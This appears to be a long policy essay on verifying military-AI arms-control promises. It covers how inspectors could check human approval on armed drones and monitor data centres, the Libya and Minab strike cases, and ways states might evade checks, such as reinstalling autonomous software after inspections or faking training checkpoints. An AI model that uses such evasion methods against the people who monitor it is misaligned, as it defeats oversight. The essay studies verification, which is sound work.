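Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies comply while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese ones do not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up.

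They also think verification is hopeless, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could detect. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They propose instead that the United States deny China chips, software and cloud computing for as long as it can. They estimate that these advantages will be useful for five to ten years.

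The Soviet record supports part of this. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no inspectors, and the United States had no way to make it stop. But the Soviet Union also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with inspectors, so its record is a better argument for verification than against every agreement. Versailles is a weaker example for Dodge and Hochberg's argument because, as they acknowledge, other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, which better inspection would not have changed.

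Their claim about China's intentions is harder to assess because they infer it from China's conduct in trade and its position in the AI race, without direct evidence of what Chinese leaders plan to do with an AI agreement. Trump voiced a similar suspicion in September, saying that China wanted to "stop our progress" because America was ahead. China's refusal to endorse the La Coruña text in February counts somewhat against their claim, since a government that planned to sign agreements and break them could have signed that one without giving anything up.

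Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, makes the Chinese case in an article for the Hong Kong site HK01. Li also sees a prisoner's dilemma in AI, including its military uses, and recommends that the two countries notify each other of incidents and set red lines for high-risk behaviour. Dodge and Hochberg would expect a Chinese state expert to write this whatever Beijing intended, so the article does little to settle the dispute.

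They cite chip smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers' use of foreign cloud services as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the export controls they favor instead can be evaded in the same ways. They could fairly answer that imperfect export controls still slow China down without restraining the United States, whereas a treaty that can be evaded restrains only the side that obeys it.

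The argument is strongest against a cap on training, which would slow the leader, and much weaker against the promise made in Shenzhen. Keeping a person involved in military operations does not stop an American company from training a better model, and Bessent said the competition would continue. The promise is also not a treaty that American courts could enforce against only one side.

China could still gain by cheating if human approval made American forces slower than its own, but how much it would gain depends on the weapon. A leader has good reason to keep software from starting a nuclear war whatever a rival does, so a promise about nuclear launch needs little outside enforcement. Against a swarm of incoming drones, a few seconds could decide whether a ship survives, and a navy that required human approval for every shot might lose. The two governments can therefore accept an unverified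 promise about nuclear launch, but it would be unwise to rely on one about drone defense.

### What would show that the promise mattered

A promise that nobody can check may still affect what officials do at home. A Pentagon lawyer can cite it to oppose a system that would start an attack on its own, and a Chinese official can do the same without appearing to criticise the army's plans. It also gives each government a reason to ask questions at the next meeting. It would do little in a crisis, because a general who feared a surprise attack would not be reassured by a statement Bessent made on television.

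Continued human control over nuclear launch would be poor evidence that the promise had worked, since both countries already had reasons to maintain that control. A change that put either country at a disadvantage would be better evidence. The Pentagon could require a person to approve a defined class of operations, or delay a weapon that did not allow for such approval. The first written rules for the Autonomous Warfare Command will be an early test. China could publish its own definition of human control, or at least repeat the clause on major military actions in an official text. Either government could use the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other had not yet discovered.

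Such evidence would be easier to find in the United States, where Congress holds hearings and the Pentagon publishes much of its budget. The lack of Chinese documents would not prove that China had ignored the promise, but it would leave American officials dependent on their intelligence services.

Public reports up to early December describe none of these steps. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. They could at least publish the Shenzhen promise in both languages there.

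## Checking whether a human or software decides in an armed drone

Anyone checking a promise of human control would eventually have to examine a weapon, such as a drone with a camera, a radio, a computer and two small missiles. In *approval mode*, the drone's software finds a vehicle, shows it to an operator at a distant console and waits for permission to fire. In *autonomous mode*, it fires without waiting. Suppose a treaty allows approval mode and bans autonomous mode, and the owner declares that the drone uses only approval mode.

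No such treaty exists, but such a drone is plausible. Around 40 countries have armed drones, according to Altmann (2024) in *Verification Is Possible*. Governments in Geneva have spent years discussing weapons much like this one.

### One aircraft, two modes

The drone looks the same whether a human or the software decides to strike. It needs the camera and image-recognition software even when an operator approves each strike, because the software finds the vehicles that the operator sees. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* states that "software leaves nothing to weigh or count." An inspector therefore has no equivalent of the neutrons that identified an SS-20.

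Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots, warned that making a supervised weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Every drone in a fleet may have an autonomous mode that is installed but switched off.

Under the Geneva chair's ruling, each of these drones would count as an autonomous weapon, but that would violate a treaty only if the treaty banned the capability. If the treaty bans only the use of autonomous mode, the owner can say the mode is a backup in case an enemy jams the radio. That excuse is plausible because autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant link to an operator, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains.

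The owner can also install autonomous mode after the inspector leaves. The owner can send the update to every drone the same way as new maps and security fixes, then restore the old version before the next visit.

Few owners would let an inspector read the software anyway, because the code and training data show what the drone looks for. If it recognises rocket launchers by the heat of their engines, a rival who learned this could cover the engines or light fires as decoys. The target list for a mission would also reveal what the owner's intelligence services know. The software recognises vehicles with a trained model, and an inspector could learn little about how that model works from its weights. Test flights are less intrusive, but software may behave differently in a test than in combat.

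Approval can also be an empty formality, as it would be for an officer who had 14 seconds for each target. If an operator approves every target, the drones are still in approval mode, but the software is in effect making the decisions.

Gubrud and Altmann noticed a similar weakness in the Pentagon's rules of the time, which required operators to "select" targets but did not explain what selecting involved. They asked whether an operator with only one target on the screen could just say "Go". Under their own, much stricter standard, the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. The commander would need enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. An army that bought the software to save time would find this standard hard to accept.

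### What 59 inspections can find

Inspectors do not have to examine every drone if they choose at random. Say that a country has several thousand drones and 5 percent of them carry forbidden software. Each drone the inspectors pick then has a 95 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 59 in a row are clean is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one drone with the forbidden software. For the same chance, they would need only 14 inspections if 20 percent of the fleet had it, but 299 if 1 percent did.

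For large fleets, the number of inspections needed hardly depends on fleet size, so 59 inspections work about as well for 50,000 drones as for 5,000. Inspectors must examine a larger share of a small fleet. In a fleet of 100 drones with five illicit ones, they would have to examine 45 for the same chance of success.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise forbidden software. If they missed it half the time, 59 inspections would give them only a 78 percent chance of finding any, and they would need 119 to reach 95 percent.

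The bigger problem is that inspection results can quickly become outdated. A clean sample of missiles remains good evidence for months, but a country could change the software on thousands of drones overnight. If inspectors find nothing on Monday and the owner sends out an update on Tuesday, the share of illicit drones can go from zero to 100 percent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because even inspectors who examined every drone on Monday would have no evidence about the software installed on Tuesday.

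Surprise visits would help if inspectors arrived quickly enough. Under the INF Treaty, the host had nine hours to get inspectors to a missile base, which would probably be enough time to restore the old software on most of the drones there. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what software the drones run between visits.

### Tracing the order to fire

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes several ways to check whether a system contains AI and what that AI can command. The main one does not require reading most of the software.

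A drone consists of connected subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release. The owner would open weapons release to inspectors as a *verification zone* and could keep other subsystems closed as *quarantine zones*. Inspectors would assume that the closed zones contain AI and would trace every route by which an order to fire could reach the missiles. If any route starts in a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection because software could be giving the order. It passes if orders can come only from a human operator, through parts the inspectors have examined.

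The owner could separate the zones physically, by leaving no connection between them, or with a *checkpoint*, a program that every instruction to the weapons must pass through. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from the navigation software but block an order to fire. It could be short enough for inspectors to understand, and reading it would not reveal how the drone recognises a tank.

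This is CSET's most promising idea, because inspectors don't have to understand the AI to check whether it can fire the weapon. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide easily, so armies would probably have to introduce the zones gradually in new designs. Opening part of a weapon to inspectors would also create cybersecurity risks.

The order to fire also arrives by radio, and nothing on the drone shows whether a person or a program sent it. An owner could pass the inspection and then let a computer on the ground approve every request to fire. Inspectors would have to examine the ground console as well, and any other transmitter that had the right codes.

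CSET's hardware inspection is simpler because inspectors would look for AI chips in the drone, or only in its weapons subsystem, without reading any code. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI programs, usually more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. The inspection has become less useful since then, as manufacturers now build AI circuits into many ordinary phone processors. The drone in the example also needs to recognise images in approval mode, so finding an AI chip would not show which mode it uses.

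### Noticing a change after the inspectors leave

Mittelsteadt suggests detecting later updates with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. One common method reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters, and changing a single letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, so inspectors could record the hash of the drone's software, leave without a copy of the software, and repeat the calculation on their next visit. A device on the drone could also calculate the hash from time to time and broadcast it.

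In attestation, a security chip on the drone hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector sends a random number that the signed result must include, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Cloud companies already use similar methods to show customers what software a server is running.

A hash shows that the software has changed but not how. Either a security fix or a new autonomous mode would produce a new hash. Inspectors would have to examine the software again to tell which it was, and an army at war might update its drones every week.

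The setting that turns human approval on and off makes verification by hash harder. If the hash covers only the program, the owner can change the setting without changing the hash. A hash that also covers settings and mission data will change with every new map and target list. Engineers could hash the approval setting separately, but inspectors would first have to confirm that no other setting had the same effect.

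Attestation also covers only the computer that the security chip monitors. An owner could connect a second computer to the missiles, so inspectors would still have to trace the wiring. They would have to trust the chip too, although the inspected state might have built it or chosen the supplier. Few armies would let their drones broadcast signed statements during a war, because an enemy could use the signals to find the drones. The owner could store the statements and hand them over later, but by then other states might have lost the chance to respond.

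Mittelsteadt also considers giving inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still runs but nobody can read. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had found that the best available scrambling took only about a day's work to crack.

CSET's most unusual proposal is to monitor the faint electromagnetic signals (*Van Eck radiation*) from a running computer. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns and report any new one, without reading the code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But nearby power lines, radar jammers and wear on the drone's chips could all change the patterns. Mittelsteadt describes the sensor as theoretical and still to be developed, and the 99 percent detection rate is weak evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm on a battlefield.

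### Behaviour without an agreed measurement

These methods can show what software is on a drone or where its orders come from, but not how the software will behave. Fujimoto and Benz consider this the main gap in verifying military AI, because governments have not agreed on how to define or measure a dangerous capability. The INF inspectors had a benchmark for each missile and a tolerance of 50 percent. For the drone, governments would have to agree on what counts as an unapproved attack, where and in what weather to test for one, and how many failures to allow.

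Test flights can partly check whether a drone attacks without human approval. If it did so at random in one flight out of 100, 299 test flights would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault. But software failures are often not random and may occur mainly in snow, in smoke or after the radio link fails. Flying 299 tests over a sunny desert would not reveal those failures.

Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as weights, code, training data and logs, and on how to protect privacy. They also suggest monitoring the compute that goes into military AI, because inspectors can measure it. They think compute tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but acknowledge that researchers still have to test this.

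Limits on computing power would probably do little to ensure that a human approves an armed drone's strikes. A model small enough to run on a drone may need little compute to train, and switching off the approval requirement needs almost none. Compute limits are better suited to the large systems that analyse intelligence or advise commanders, and inspectors would apply them at the computing sites rather than to the aircraft.

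Inspectors could check a rule about who approves strikes even without an agreed measurement, because they can trace an order to fire without predicting everything the model might do.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

Another approach is to regulate the aircraft instead of the software, as Lamberth and Scharre suggest for small armed drones. Gubrud and Altmann write that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for people. But such a ban is unlikely because so many countries now have armed drones. Narrower limits might be more acceptable, although none would show whether a human or software decides.

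| Visible feature | What inspectors could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Size, fuel or battery capacity, test flights | A short-range drone can be fully autonomous |
| Numbers | Drones at bases and leaving factories | Any of them could use either mode |
| Communications link | Antennas, receivers or cables | A link lets an operator take part but does not show that one does |
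| Consoles | The number of consoles for each drone | An ordinary laptop may serve as a console |

Inspectors could learn more from a missing communications link than from a working one. A drone with no receiver cannot get an operator's approval after launch, so inspectors could reject it without reading its code, unless its operator had already chosen the target. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that trail an optical fibre, which an enemy cannot jam. Requiring such a cable would remove the usual excuse for an autonomous backup, but it would also limit the drone's range, and a program could still be giving the approvals at the other end.

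Limits on the range and number of armed drones reduce what a state could gain by cheating. If a country has only 200 short-range drones, switching them all to autonomous mode would pose little threat to most of its rivals. Such limits might therefore be useful even when governments cannot verify human control.

### Sealing the record of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, so they proposed checking attacks afterwards. In the example, their scheme would work like this:

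1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack a target.
3. The owner keeps this record. A device on the console calculates its hash and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine.
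4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the missile leaves.
5. Inspectors regularly collect the data from both boxes. After a suspicious attack, they ask the owner for the full record and calculate its hash. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the console sealed it.

The hashes would reveal nothing about tactics if they leaked, and the owner could show an inquiry selected parts of a record without disclosing the rest. The recorded times would also help show whether a command caused a launch. If the console sealed a command at 14:03:07, that command could have caused a launch at 14:03:09 but not one at 14:03:05.

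Of these remedies, sealed records come closest to checking what governments have promised, because they preserve evidence of the decision itself. They would also expose rushed approval: the drone's owner could hardly claim meaningful control if the record showed an operator approving a blurred image after two seconds.

A state might want the records to protect itself. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning from the AI policy researcher Chris Meserole that if a military AI accident looked like an act of aggression, the two sides would find it very hard to de-escalate. They add that AI failures are often hard to explain convincingly. A sealed record would at least let the state at fault show what its officers had seen and ordered.

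But a matching hash proves only that a record is unaltered, not that it shows what really happened. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An owner could film an officer pressing a button while software made every choice. The owner could also keep some drones off the register, and their attacks would leave no sealed record. But if investigators recovered a drone without a glass box, that alone would be evidence of a violation.

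The owner would also hold the full records and could refuse to produce them. A refusal would not prove a violation, just as Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors did not. Inspectors would have to visit the boxes regularly, even during a war.

Gubrud and Altmann called their scheme initial thinking rather than a finished design. Altmann still argued for secure records in 2024, but no arms treaty requires them. Two attacks show how much investigators can learn without such records.

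### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported on fighting there the year before. Turkish-backed forces of the UN-recognised government had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that these forces attacked Haftar's troops with drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and flies into its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons' programming allowed them to attack without a data connection to an operator.

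The panel's claim was less definite than the reports of some news outlets, which presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. The panel wrote that the troops were "remotely engaged", which could mean that people controlled the drones. It did not identify a strike in which software had chosen the target, or say that such a strike had killed anyone. A weapon's programming also shows what it can do, but not which mode somebody used on a particular day.

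STM, the manufacturer, disputes that the drone attacked by itself. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. But STM had advertised the drone as autonomous and promoted its machine-learning software. It may have exaggerated the drone's capability in its advertising or played it down afterwards. Or "autonomous" may have meant only that the drone could fly and follow a target by itself.

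The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. This was enough for its main task, because supplying the weapon violated the embargo. To establish whether a human or the software had decided to attack, investigators would have needed the drone's settings and log, the operator's recordings and any radio traffic between the drone and the operator. The panel published none of these records, and they do not appear to have become public since. No later official finding appears to have settled the question.

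### Minab, 2026

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The dispute is about how the school came to be on the target list, and what part the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, played. No one claims that the missiles chose the target themselves. US officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven, which is made by the American company Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

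The Pentagon has published no findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Public reporting up to early December gives no sign of its release. Donald Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, which NPR, the American public radio network, confirmed.

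Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on anonymous officials, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The Trump administration then ordered a large attack at short notice, which left planners less time to check targets. The military had also cut the teams that work to protect civilians.

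US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets in parallel and had chosen some of them earlier, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on the school.

According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images contributed to the attack. That is a weaker claim than saying that AI chose the school. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff relied too heavily on Maven to warn them about outdated or conflicting data. Why they expected such warnings is unclear. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. It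 has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the software could have done more, but not that it malfunctioned.

Other accounts blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command that carried out the attack, says people make the final decision about what to attack and when.

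The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used within Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in the war but did not draw up target lists. Air Force Times describes it as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. The accounts may partly agree if Claude ranked targets that others had already listed, but confirming this would require the system's logs.

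Al Jazeera suggests a rival explanation, that the attack may have been deliberate. Its analysis of satellite images found that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years. The images are good evidence that planners could have recognised the school, but not of what they knew or intended.

Based on the public evidence, the most likely cause of the error at Minab is an outdated database entry that nobody corrected. Wan and colleagues were only partly right to blame outdated data in Maven, because the error seems to have begun in the database that supplied it. The United States has also hit the wrong people without using Maven. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. AI may still have made the Minab error harder to catch, by adding to the number of targets or giving staff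 too much confidence in the data.

Journalists and outside investigators used satellite images and witness accounts to show that the site was a school and that the planners had missed visible signs of it. But they did not have the records of the decision, which would show what Maven displayed for the site, whether it gave any warning, who approved the target and how long that person spent on it. Officials still have not told the public whether anyone verified that the target was accurate.

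Sealed records would have preserved this evidence, but the Pentagon would still have controlled access to it and might have had legal reasons to withhold it. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness required for a war crime. A log showing that the software was not at fault could therefore help to convict an officer.

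Even complete records might show no breach of a promise to keep humans involved. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who think that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. If so, an inspector who checked only whether a person had approved each target could have judged the strike on the school compliant.

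Congress may get the report before any foreign investigator does. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. But in October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

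## Monitoring the data centres that train and run AI

Many researchers favour verifying AI agreements at the data centres where companies and governments train and run large models, rather than on the weapons. An army can change the software on a drone overnight, but it cannot quickly build or easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

Their proposals centre on AI chips. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, also considered tracking AI's other inputs, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily. Checking the chips at one data centre can also cover every military unit that relies on the model trained there.

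These methods suit only rules about large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues include limits on large models specialised for military purposes among the rules they think inspectors might check, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

### A large training run and a small one

An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing, can in theory perform almost 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, would then occupy 100,000 chips for nearly five months:

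5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

A data centre with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. That is roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes use.

Now suppose that an army wants a small model to recognise vehicles in drone footage, and that 10^20 FLOP is enough to train it. One chip can do the job:

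10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days

The chip uses about as much power as a hairdryer, and an outsider would almost certainly not notice it. The computing that the big site uses for its one large run could train five million of these small models.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, while smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings.

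### Six ways to watch a data centre

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues list four claims that inspectors would have to check: the operator did the work it declared, the work followed the rules, the declared chips did nothing else, and nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. All four checks have to be reliable, because a cheat needs to get past only the weakest one.

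They then describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Their account draws on 18 expert interviews. Many of the technologies it describes do not exist yet.

| Layer | Evidence | What inspectors could miss | What the host might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data that the chips used | Work on chips with broken security | Little if the security holds, the model itself if it fails | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
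| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic, and work that stays inside one server | Parts of the model and its data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Small jobs within the margin of error | Patterns of activity | The sensors are simple, but interpreting the readings is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team | Whatever staff disclose beyond the agreed subjects | Could start soon |
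| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | People who lie well | The same | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Well-guarded projects | Anything the spies find | Already in use |

Chips could provide the most precise evidence through attestation, the same method that might identify software on a drone. The chip would start only with approved system software, then sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of these features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Those partners wanted the test to work, but a government might want to cheat, and such features have a poor record against attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module certified to a high security standard.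 Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because they are separate devices that both sides could design together and take apart. A tap reads the data that chips exchange, which they do constantly in a large training run. A sensor might measure only power. Inspectors would look for declared work that seemed too slow, used too much electricity or produced the wrong pattern of readings. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. It would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

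The last three layers depend mainly on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, and a government might struggle to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that workers who spot a false declaration can report it. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. A state that punishes disclosure severely can also keep a large secret for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme, although foreign inspectors did not regularly interview that programme's staff.

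Baker and colleagues are right that the layers reinforce one another. For example, an engineer who helped tamper with a chip could later report it. But the layers are less independent for undeclared chips. An inspector cannot attach a tap or a meter to a machine in an unknown building, so the technical layers have to rely on tracking chips from the factory or locking them so that they cannot do forbidden work.

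### How to check a declared run

Suppose the operator of the large site declares its run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the agreement allows the run on certain conditions. Inspectors could check the declaration in five steps.

1. *Declare the work.* The operator lists its chips and gives inspectors hashes of the training code and data. The hashes fix the declaration without disclosing its contents.
2. *Count the chips.* Inspectors compare the serial numbers in randomly chosen racks with the list. They leave cameras and seals behind to show whether anyone moves or replaces the chips.
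3. *Record samples.* During training the operator regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a *checkpoint*, and immediately hands over its hash. The operator can no longer rewrite the history of the run afterwards.
4. *Recompute some of the work.* Inspectors pick intervals between checkpoints at random. They repeat the training for each interval on machines they trust, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.
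5. *Look for unexplained computing.* Inspectors estimate how much work the chips could have done in 145 days and subtract everything the operator has declared.

The trusted machines would form a small data centre guarded by both sides. The inspectors supply and operate the chips, so they can trust the result. The host controls what leaves the building, and might let the inspectors take out only a pass or fail result. The host must put its secrets into equipment that someone else built, as with the information barriers for nuclear warheads.

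Recomputing a sample is practical if the cheating is extensive. Suppose the operator saves 10,000 checkpoints, one about every 21 minutes, and falsifies 5 percent of the intervals between them. As with the drones, 59 random checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. A trusted site with 1,000 chips could repeat those 59 intervals in about 85 days, so it could keep up with the run.

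If only ten intervals were false, inspectors would have to recompute about a quarter of the run for the same chance of success, which is far too much for 1,000 chips. Ten intervals take up only three and a half hours of the site's time, but that is enough computing for 5,000 of the small targeting models.

The fifth step has a similar limit. Even if the inspectors' estimate is accurate to 2 percent, which would be very good, 10^25 FLOP could go undetected, enough to train 100,000 small targeting models. Inspectors might reliably detect a second frontier model at the site but miss these smaller ones.

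### Recomputing without seeing the secrets

An honest operator can fail a check that requires an exact match. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and small differences accumulate over a long calculation. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance, as they did for the Soviet missiles. If it is too strict, they will accuse honest operators, and if it is too loose, they will miss cheating. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that compares gradients (the calculated adjustments to a model's weights) and sets the tolerance from experiments.

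Operators might also invent a convincing series of checkpoints for training that never happened. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem, though they report that researchers have proposed extra tests for them.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a way to reduce the computation needed for rechecking. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a model into blocks of layers and saves hashes of the data that pass between them. A client can then choose a few layers and training steps and recompute only those on secure hardware. *Training Witnesses* (2026) relies mostly on hashing, which takes much less computation than training. Its protocol is designed to work even if a dishonest trainer fully controls the training script, data and storage. However, it gives the verifier the complete starting state of the training run, which a government may not want to hand to a rival.

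Zero-knowledge proofs would protect military secrets best. In theory, they would also remove the need for a shared building, because the operator could prove that it had trained the model as declared without handing over the weights or the data. But *OVIG* finds current proof systems costly and difficult to deploy at scale for the routine training of large models, so they are not yet practical for the runs that inspectors can see.

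AFTUNE also comes from a commercial setting, in which a customer wants to know whether a company did the work it charged for, and the company could save some money by cheating. A government that cheats on an arms agreement could spend billions of dollars on deception and may control the chip factory, the data centre and the staff. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary computer security usually lets the user trust at least one of these.

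### Watching what leaves the building

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for checking inference as well as training. It would sit on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world, calculate a hash of all the data that passed and send the hashes to inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later choose a hash and ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced it.

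Random checks are much more practical for records than for recomputing a training run, because records are small and plentiful. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles.

An operator could try to hide messages in the timing of the data or in the technical labels attached to each packet, so the device would even out the timing and rewrite the labels. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors received. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors. This matters because a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found no single way to prove that a chip is free of sabotage.

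The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden work out of the building by cable, but it would not stop the work itself. It also relies on someone watching for other routes, since a technician could carry a small targeting model out on a memory card. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months, so the price is no obstacle to testing the design.

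For military AI, the timing of the hashes might be as useful as the hashes themselves. If a headquarters used a large model to propose targets, investigators could compare the data centre's sealed records of what the model proposed, and when, with the officers' approvals. The army would still own the records, as it did after the attack on Minab.

### More access in place of better technology

Most of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart studied need years of research, but they found that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, rather than wait for chips that can securely report their own location.

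Inspectors could also limit the cables between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the rest of the site. The site could still run language models, because text takes up little data, but training one model across many groups would be impractical because they would constantly have to share enormous updates. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, although they would need to keep monitoring the cables.

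*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier framework for AI audits whose highest level adds destructive tests of chips and continuous monitoring for deception. According to that framework, this level was not yet feasible.

However, giving inspectors more access also exposes more sensitive information, which is the same trade-off between transparency and security. A cloud company might accept foreign inspectors in its data centres if all its competitors had to do the same. A defence ministry would be least willing to admit them to the buildings where the technology used in place of inspectors would have to be strongest.

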